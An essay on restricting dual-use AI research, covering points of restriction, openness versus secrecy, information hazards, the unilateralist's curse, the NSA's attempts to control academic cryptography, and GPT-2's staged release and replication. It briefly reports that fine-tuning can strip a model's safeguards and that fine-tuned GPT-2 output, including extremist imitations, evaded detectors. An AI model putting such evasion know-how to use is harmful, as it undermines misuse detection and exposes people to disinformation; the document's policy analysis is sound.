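# Restricting exploratory AI research when misuse could be severe

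## What can be restricted in AI research, and why anyone would

Academics, students, hobbyists and many companies publish much of their research on artificial intelligence (AI), often with the code and sometimes with the trained model. Some of this research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and a small part of that could help someone do very serious damage. Biologists, cryptographers and nuclear physicists have argued for decades about withholding such results, but the argument is newer in AI. In an early set of proposals, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) suggested that researchers in areas of special concern assess a paper's risks before publishing it, and that the field look into central licensing of access to some systems.

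Restriction is hardest to think about for exploratory research, which is work that people do to find out what is possible or true, with no product or fixed application in view. A product has a maker and a purpose, and a regulator can ask about both. Someone who follows a question out of curiosity may not know what the answer will be good for, and may have nobody to answer to. (Company laboratories do exploratory work too. The term is about the aim of the work, whatever the budget.)

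A case from 2019 illustrates most of the difficulties. In February, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. By June, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich had trained a model of the same size, though he had never worked with this type of model before. He reports in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that it took about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Computing power, the expensive part, came free from a Google scheme that lends out the company's AI chips. When he told the Google team he needed more, they usually gave it to him, and they never asked for formal qualifications. He planned to put the model online on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

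Nobody in this story broke a rule. Google still offers free chips to "researchers and students everywhere" through its *TPU Research Cloud* and expects them to share their results with the world. In its *FAQ*, Google invites anyone to apply.

### Five points of restriction

OpenAI tried to control only the trained model. It could not control the chips, and it had already published a paper on the method. Anyone who wants to restrict a piece of research can do so in five places.

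Research can be restricted as early as the choice of question. A funder can decline to pay for a line of work, or a law can forbid it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international body sort restricted AI research into "controlled" work that states must monitor and "prohibited" work that they must prevent. Restricted research would include the design of more efficient AI chips.

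Developers can also restrict who may use tools and data. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations for defensive work. Under this arrangement, called vetted access, people use a model through its developer and only after passing a check.

Third, restrictions can apply to how the research is done. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) studied malware that an AI system steers and kept it contained during the research. The researchers also told several Canadian government bodies about the threat, and those conversations shaped the containment and what they chose to publish.

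Publication can also be restricted through prepublication review, in which an outside body examines a paper before it appears. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes this for high-risk AI organisations and researchers, and cites as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons design information by default.

The last point at which research can be restricted is the release of code or model weights, the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify it. A developer can publish a paper but withhold the weights, as OpenAI did at first, or choose a staged release, putting out weaker versions first and stronger ones later while watching for misuse.

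A ban on a question stops the useful answers along with the dangerous ones, and it comes when people know least about what the answers will be. For this reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that controls should target dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of science. A control on weights is much narrower, but by the time there are weights to control, others may already have the idea, the method and the chips, which is roughly what happened in Munich.

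### Reasons for openness

The oldest reason for openness is that other people can check the work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that outsiders with the weights can compare a developer's claims with what the model does, and that some research into how models work internally is impossible without them. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, has a stake in the matter because it publishes open-weight models. Such checks are harder when a model is withheld, as Claude Mythos Preview was. Anthropic reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them. But as *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) complains, the company did not report how often the model flagged sound code as faulty, so the public could not judge whether the decision to withhold it was a good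 one.

Open research also helps newcomers learn. The Munich student taught himself machine learning in his free time from material others had put online. If researchers kept their methods private, the field would have fewer people like him, some of whom go on to work on safety.

Defenders also need access to models. They can adapt an open model to their own systems and run it on their own machines without asking a company's permission. Two master's students who rebuilt GPT-2 made a version of this argument in *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues), arguing that models that generate text were the best available means of countering generated text.

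Finally, restriction concentrates power, because whoever decides which research is too dangerous to share also ends up with sole use of it. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay from April 2026, calls it untenable to rely on a single private company for the security of infrastructure that the whole world uses. This argument is sound, but open weights at the frontier spread power mostly to other companies, governments and well-funded universities, and do much less for a student with a laptop. The same essay guesses that a model on the scale of Mythos would need around 100 high-end chips to run, at about $10,000 a day, and *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) cites critics who doubt that even fully open releases democratise research when the work needs a datacentre.

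### Reasons for restriction

A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone determined can still find a copy. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. Waiting has a downside too, because the year of research that others could have done with the model is permanently lost.

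Very few people are needed to cause some harms. Suppose ten million people can download a tool, and one in a million of them would use it to kill as many people as possible. That is ten people, and a safeguard that stopped nine of them would not solve the problem. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) ties this to Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis: if some technology allowed catastrophic destruction with widely available materials, open science would itself become a weakness of civilisation. No AI release so far has done anything like this, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies think some of their unreleased models may be too dangerous ever to release.

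The third, more modest reason is that defenders need time. Even the April essay defending open models calls it a blessing that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed laboratories can do. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence. It compares the large US firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese technology firms that had none. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from a base of 1.4%.

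That share fell because the firms disclosed so many more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. So the study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, and weaker evidence that the head start prevented attacks. Anthropic also picked the firms, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the fixes. The restriction put Chinese and Russian firms at a disadvantage, along with independent researchers who hunt for flaws for bounties, because none of them could get the model. The researchers who had specialised in the chosen firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved on to other companies' software.

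### Three ideas for weighing a release

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. His distinctions show how little a given restriction may cover. A data hazard lies in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without any details, since a capable physicist who knows only that a fission bomb is possible can conclude that the search is worth the effort. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public, because an attacker with a thousand options learns which one the experts worry about. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights, it limited only the data hazard, because the idea was public and the announcement drew a great deal of attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires by drawing attention.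 His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and knowledge. If ten free models can already write a convincing scam email, an eleventh adds almost nothing. The idea keeps people from blaming a new model for every harm it could conceivably cause. Its weakness, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, is that small additions accumulate. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before look tolerable individually but raise it by 63% together.

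The offence-defence balance describes whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, contrast two kinds of flaw. When someone reports a software bug, the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, so disclosure tends to favour defence. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which is expensive, so the knowledge stayed useful to burglars for much longer. AI researchers have tended to borrow their intuitions from the software case, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these apply to AI.

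### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups often hold the same dangerous result, and each can release it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that harmful releases then happen too often, even if everyone means well, because the result gets out if even the most optimistic group favors release. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept it secret. In the late 1970s, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication.

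Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each group that has it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. All N groups judge it correctly with probability 0.9^N, so the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^N. That chance is 41% for 5 groups and 88% for 20, even though each group's chance of error is still 10%.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that one group's mistake doesn't change the likelihood of another's. But real groups read the same papers and run the same tests. If they all shared the same blind spot, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance would stay at 10% however many groups there were. The real chance is usually between 10% and 88%, so the 88% figure is a simple model's result rather than a forecast.

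Nor does it follow that every group should have a veto. Suppose each group also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous. With five groups and independent errors, the rule for deciding makes an enormous difference:

| Rule | A dangerous model gets out | A safe model stays locked away |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
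| Any one group can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how many of the models are dangerous, and on how much worse it is to allow a dangerous model than to block a harmless one. Letting people go ahead on their own judgement works well if nearly all research is harmless, as the title of one critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, suggests. The same approach works badly if a single mistake could be a catastrophe.

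*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not a law of nature, because groups can also correct for it themselves. A group that knows others have the same result and have kept quiet should treat their silence as evidence and demand a stronger case before it acts. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests a simpler remedy, "comply in action, defy in thought", which means keeping your own opinion but following a common rule. This remedy requires a common rule, and the Munich student had none to follow.

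### What to ask of each case

Gabrielle Samuel, a social scientist who interviewed AI researchers at British universities, wrote after the GPT-2 affair that nobody had settled who should decide such things, or how likely and how large a harm must be before it justifies withholding research. The cases that follow give different answers, and six questions make them comparable:

- What did people fear?
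- Which of the five points did they restrict?
- Who decided?
- Whom did the restriction shut out?
- How soon did others catch up?
- What happened afterwards?

If no harm followed a restriction, the restriction may have worked, or the fear may have been wrong from the start. Knowing how long others took to catch up helps to tell which. If what was withheld has become freely available and nobody has done much damage with it, the original fear looks exaggerated, unless defenders used the delay to prepare.

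## Academic cryptography and US secrecy rules, 1975 to 1999

Until the 1970s, most advanced American work on cryptography, the science of secret codes, took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects those of the US government. In 1976 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a paper that ended this near-monopoly. Their method lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. It still considered the technique classified, according to an internal agency history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

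*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that the NSA worried foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn from published papers that their existing codes were weak. The agency also worried that academics might accidentally discover the principles behind America's own codes, which nobody could replace quickly. Some of the equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030.

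### The conference letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warned the institute by letter that US arms-export rules covered articles on encryption, and that it and its authors could face prosecution. The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

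Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and it would not tell him. He then went to Stanford's lawyer, who concluded that publishing was legal. The lawyer added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would harm a student more than it would a tenured professor. Both students still wanted to present until they talked to their families. In October they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

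A letter with no official backing was enough to silence the two people with the least protection. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. But that opinion was not binding, as Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, and the rules stayed in place.

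Patent law gave the NSA a stronger tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida learned of a secrecy order under which he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal.

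After protests and wide press coverage, the Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in print. Middle managers had requested it and nobody above them had checked it, so he set up a review by senior staff. He then approved another order himself, on a cheap voice scrambler that engineers in Seattle wanted to sell. The reviewers had disagreed, and he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. The government lifted that order in October.

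Inman's rule effectively lets the most cautious reviewer decide, which usually means that some harmless inventions are kept secret. Nobody outside the agencies was correcting for this. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), called the Davida order unjustified and found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

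### Control through research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff had looked into this two years earlier and found no such directive covering research. They agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for technical comment but kept the funding decisions for themselves.

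Grant proposals turned out to be a poor guide to research results. The NSA had reviewed and approved an earlier application from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Rivest used that grant to develop RSA with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, and that RSA came to secure most encrypted internet traffic. According to the agency's internal history, the application was worded so generally that nobody spotted the threat.

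By 1980 the reviewers were more alert. Inman wrote to the NSF that openly publishing the likely results of two new proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding. In August an NSF official told Adleman by phone that the foundation would not pay for parts of his project, and the next day Inman called to offer NSA money. Adleman turned it down. He wanted to know what would happen if the agency decided to classify his work and he refused, and he feared he would have no due process. Rivest was alarmed because Adleman's research was about what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question for all of computer science.

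The NSF funded Adleman in December on the condition that he report any result that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest's grant. It considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different terms.

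### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman would have preferred a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which applies even to the work of private citizens. *Regulating Contested Reality*, from Technology's Stories, quotes a speech in which he said he worried that the government had too little power over nongovernmental cryptography, while others worried that it had too much. But Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls, and the proposal failed.

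He turned to voluntary review instead. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists whom professional societies had nominated, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review first and rejected it. None of them had sought a security clearance for the task, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was really necessary, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. They recommended a trial of the following scheme:

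1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which research areas it wants to see.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send in their manuscripts at the same time as they submit them to a journal.
3. The NSA returns each manuscript promptly. If it wants changes, cuts or a delay, it explains why as far as is feasible.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two of them and the President's science adviser appoints three.
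5. Authors and journals have no duty to take part or to comply, so they can publish the paper unchanged whatever the NSA wants.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for it.

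By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Later accounts disagree about whether the scheme worked. Pierce argued in 1984 that it had failed because researchers mostly ignored it. In *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the National Research Council described it as still running, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting effect on academic research. Inman recalled much later that it broke down after about a decade, as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

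The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the scheme had been running for two years by then, the 46 papers were at least 23% of the total. This suggests that not everyone ignored the scheme, though most papers may never have gone through it.

The NSA, for its part, feared that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and that this would become more likely as private money drew more people into the field. The scheme could not prevent this. A journal's referees could be reading a paper before the NSA had finished reviewing it, and an author determined to publish could choose not to submit it to the agency. The good record with 46 papers is weak evidence on this point, because breakthroughs are rare and two years is a short time. The two results that had worried the agency most were public before the scheme began. In 1977 the inventors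 of RSA had offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for a copy.

Wallerstein thought the scheme depended on three unusual features of cryptography. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other. The NSA used cryptography itself, so it had the technical competence to judge the papers. And very few papers caused trouble, so review placed little burden on authors. He warned that other sciences lacked these features, which would make it far harder for the government to judge how a single paper might affect national security. Cryptography soon stopped being such a small, close-knit field, and if Inman's memory is right, this ended the scheme.

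### Fundamental research and the export rules

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academy of Sciences panel, which concluded that secrecy would inhibit science and make the country less secure in the end. In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which largely adopted an open approach. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to industrial development or proprietary work. The results of federally funded fundamental research are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires controlling them, the government must do so by classifying the work.

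The directive thus rejects the NSA's practice of leaving research officially open while pressing authors to hold it back. But it has two large gaps. It covers only federally funded research, so it does not protect a hobbyist or a company. It also makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, which included the export laws. By the late 1990s the Commerce Department exempted most software that came out of fundamental research from its export rules, but not encryption software.

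During the 1990s the export rules became the government's main means of controlling encryption. Most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits counted as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try one after another. The 56-bit keys of the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) had 65,536 times as many. In 1993 the White House also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities recover the key. Nearly all the written comments from the public opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard.

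Controls of this kind were much easier to enforce than controls on papers, because a company has products to ship and needs the regulator's goodwill. In *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997), a witness from the telecommunications company Qualcomm described a licence application that spent 42 days at the State Department, came back without a decision when responsibility moved to the Commerce Department, and took another 42 days there. Companies also told the National Research Council that they had good reason to keep their complaints private.

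### Bernstein v. United States

The same rules restricted research by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley. He noticed that they covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody can work backwards from the result. He thought the distinction was absurd, because anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. To demonstrate this he wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper. Putting the code on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could download it. The department dropped its claim about the paper in 1995, after he had sued.

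Bernstein argued that this was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking or publishing, and that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The courts ruled on the case repeatedly:

| Date | Court | Ruling | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | District court | Source code is speech under the First Amendment, so the case can go ahead | The later district rulings followed it |
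| December 1996 | District court | The arms-export rules are an unconstitutional prior restraint | The government had just moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's rules |
| August 1997 | District court | The Commerce rules are unconstitutional too, and the government may not enforce them against Bernstein or others who use, discuss or publish his program | The court suspended its order during the appeal |
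| May 1999 | Appeals court, three judges | Upheld the 1997 judgment by two to one, on narrower grounds | The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to hear the case again |
| April 2000 | Appeals court | Sent the case back without a new decision on free speech, because the government had changed the rules | Bernstein challenged the new rules |
| 2003 | District court | Bernstein lacks standing to sue | The case ended |

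Judge Betty Fletcher's May 1999 opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* contains the fullest reasoning. She wrote that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code can also run a computer, but Fletcher did not accept that a text loses its protection because it is also useful. She also found that the licensing system lacked basic safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test. They had to decide within 90 days, but no limit applied once a case had gone to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

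The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that most people want encryption code for what it does and never read it. He compared exporting it to handing over a machine. He accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim as an academic, but he did not think this justified striking down the rules for everyone.

People often cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, and they often overstate its authority. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew its 1999 opinion, which therefore has no force as precedent. The district court's rulings do not bind other courts, although Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia still calls the 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption. A different appeals court did hold in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source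 code, but this kind of protection still leaves room for regulation.

Even if the opinion had survived, it would have left the government considerable room to regulate. Fletcher stressed that she was not calling all software expressive. She objected to licensing without clear criteria, firm deadlines or access to a court, so a review system with all three might have passed. The government also never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the nation, the narrow ground on which American courts may allow a prior restraint. Fletcher expressly left open the status of object code, the version that a machine runs and people don't normally read. An AI model's weights look more like object code than like an essay, so it is doubtful whether her argument applies to them, though it applies well to papers and training code.

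Bernstein never got a final answer. According to his account on the mailing list Politech, the looser rules still required cryptographers to send encryption software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners. The government's lawyer assured the court that the government would not enforce this requirement against researchers who work together at conferences. The judge relied on such promises when she dismissed the case, and told Bernstein he could come back if anyone threatened him with enforcement. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), he said he hoped the government would keep its word.

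### Whether openness helped security

Inman, who had tried to prevent the harm, is the best witness to how much occurred. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new codes spread much more slowly than he had expected. Foreign governments encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had projected, and the damage to national security was smaller than he had feared. Hellman adds that people who do use strong codes often make mistakes that an intelligence agency can exploit.

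This is good evidence, since Inman had every reason to remember the danger as real. But outsiders can't check it, because only the NSA knows what it failed to read. It is also unclear how much the export rules contributed to the slow uptake. Inman says good systems were available but few people outside governments wanted them. If he is right, the restrictions on products did not achieve much either.

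The benefits are easier to see. American banks were already moving about $400 billion a day by computer in 1982. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) listed banking, the power grid, the telephone network and air traffic control as systems that needed strong protection for national security. Its first recommendation was that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States (posted in Gilmore, *NRC Cryptography Report*, 1996). Inman has also changed his mind. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

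Secrecy also made it hard to trust the encryption that the government did offer, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA pressed IBM, which designed DES, to shorten the key, which weakened the standard. Other changes the agency suggested appear to have strengthened it against a form of attack that few outsiders knew about. For years outsiders could not tell which changes weakened the standard and which strengthened it, and many suspected a deliberate flaw.

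On this evidence, openness helped security more than it hurt, but that doesn't show the researchers decided well. Hellman has said that at the height of the dispute he listened to his ego instead of working out what was right. He realized this only later, while watching a documentary in which the makers of the atomic bomb tried to explain why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. He would still have done most of what he did, but he thinks the same reasoning could have led him to publish something as bad as nuclear weapons.

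He was fortunate in his subject, because a better code mainly protects the people who use it, and the NSA stood to lose its ability to listen in. A new way to break codes instead exposes everyone who has not yet switched to a stronger code. In 2026, the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause this kind of work.

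## GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for nine months. No law required this and no official had asked for it, whereas in the cryptography dispute a government agency had tried to restrict other people's research. During those nine months, students at two universities built copies of GPT-2 and made opposite decisions about publishing them. The case is therefore a fairly good test of whether one laboratory can withhold a model when others know roughly how to make it.

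### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. GPT-2 was mostly a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, and was more than ten times bigger. Given a sentence or two, it could continue with a page of fairly coherent prose on many subjects. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

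*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, listed four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI published a paper and a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

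The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

Many researchers were unimpressed. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl said that withholding the model made it look more important than it was. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with the company, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

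The most useful response came from Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that training a copy in a month would take about 80 graphics chips, which anyone could rent for around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He therefore expected the decision to delay a copy by at least a couple of months, and he welcomed this. In computer security, people who find a flaw are supposed to help others prepare before publishing the details, and he did not want AI to have a looser norm.

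But the decision would shut out small organisations, which could not spend the estimated $100,000, while the attacker Howard feared most, a foreign power running a disinformation campaign, could easily afford it. He thought the only practical defence was for large numbers of people to use the same tools to spot false text and answer it. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

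### The staged release

OpenAI later described the whole process as a staged release, but in February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI adopted the staged approach in May.

| 2019 | Largest version available | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
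| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave slightly lower figures for the same models, such as 117 million for the smallest.)

Between release stages, researchers at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement under which OpenAI shared them. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and they could not publish without the company's approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. This was prepublication review much like what the NSA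 had wanted from cryptographers, except that it was binding and OpenAI was reviewing papers about its own model.

OpenAI also chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that researchers could publish unflattering results without worrying about losing access.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

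At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believe text generated by GPT-2. In their first study, a person picked the better samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

The second study had no human editor. Three versions of the model each wrote 300 stories that continued the first sentence of a *Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed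 mistakes but explained them away, and none of them suggested that a machine had written the story.

In its November announcement, OpenAI gave the small final step as a reason to release the full model. The staged release weakens this argument from marginal risk. The step looked small because OpenAI compared the full model with a version it had itself published three months earlier. The increase over the May version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. A developer that releases a model in enough stages can make every stage look harmless. The study also covered only one news topic and gave no score for a real article, so readers cannot tell from it how close 6.91 comes to genuine journalism.

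OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-made, a detector that misclassified 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-made posts but also flag 49,500 posts that people wrote. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only 990.

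Attackers could make detection even harder by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on text they choose. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell from about 84% to 76%.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate extremists. They trained a separate copy on each of four collections of text: white supremacist manifestos (including several by mass shooters), speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist writings. They then had each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". Each copy soon picked up the vocabulary of its sources and mostly kept to their ideology, though the white supremacist copy once generated a call for the destruction of Christianity.

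An existing detector missed most of the fine-tuned text, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers pointed out that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would give an analyst good reason to suspect an account. They measured word choice and topics, so the study shows that an extremist group could produce propaganda this way, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

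OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little about machine learning, and it found no working code or attacks. The monitoring could not detect misuse by skilled criminals or governments, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

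### Leahy withholds his copy

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July. He had already released his code and two smaller models with *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. One of those models was slightly larger than any OpenAI had released by then.

He defended his plan in an essay of about 11,000 words. Among other things, he thought that a model like this might push people to deal better with the misinformation they already saw online. He asked readers to show him where he was wrong, and OpenAI contacted him almost immediately. He spent an hour talking with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who told him about the company's internal debates and the model's possible dangers. He found them open and respectful, but still wanted to publish.

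A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, changed Leahy's mind. He now thought that GPT-2 itself was beside the point, because someday somebody would build something truly dangerous and researchers would need accepted safety norms before then. Such norms can form only if people respect each other's concerns, even ones that may be mistaken, and don't punish anyone for delaying a release. Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments, and perhaps a majority of the people who wrote to him wanted him to publish, but he went along with OpenAI's decision. Deferring in this way while keeping one's own opinion is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend for avoiding the unilateralist's curse.

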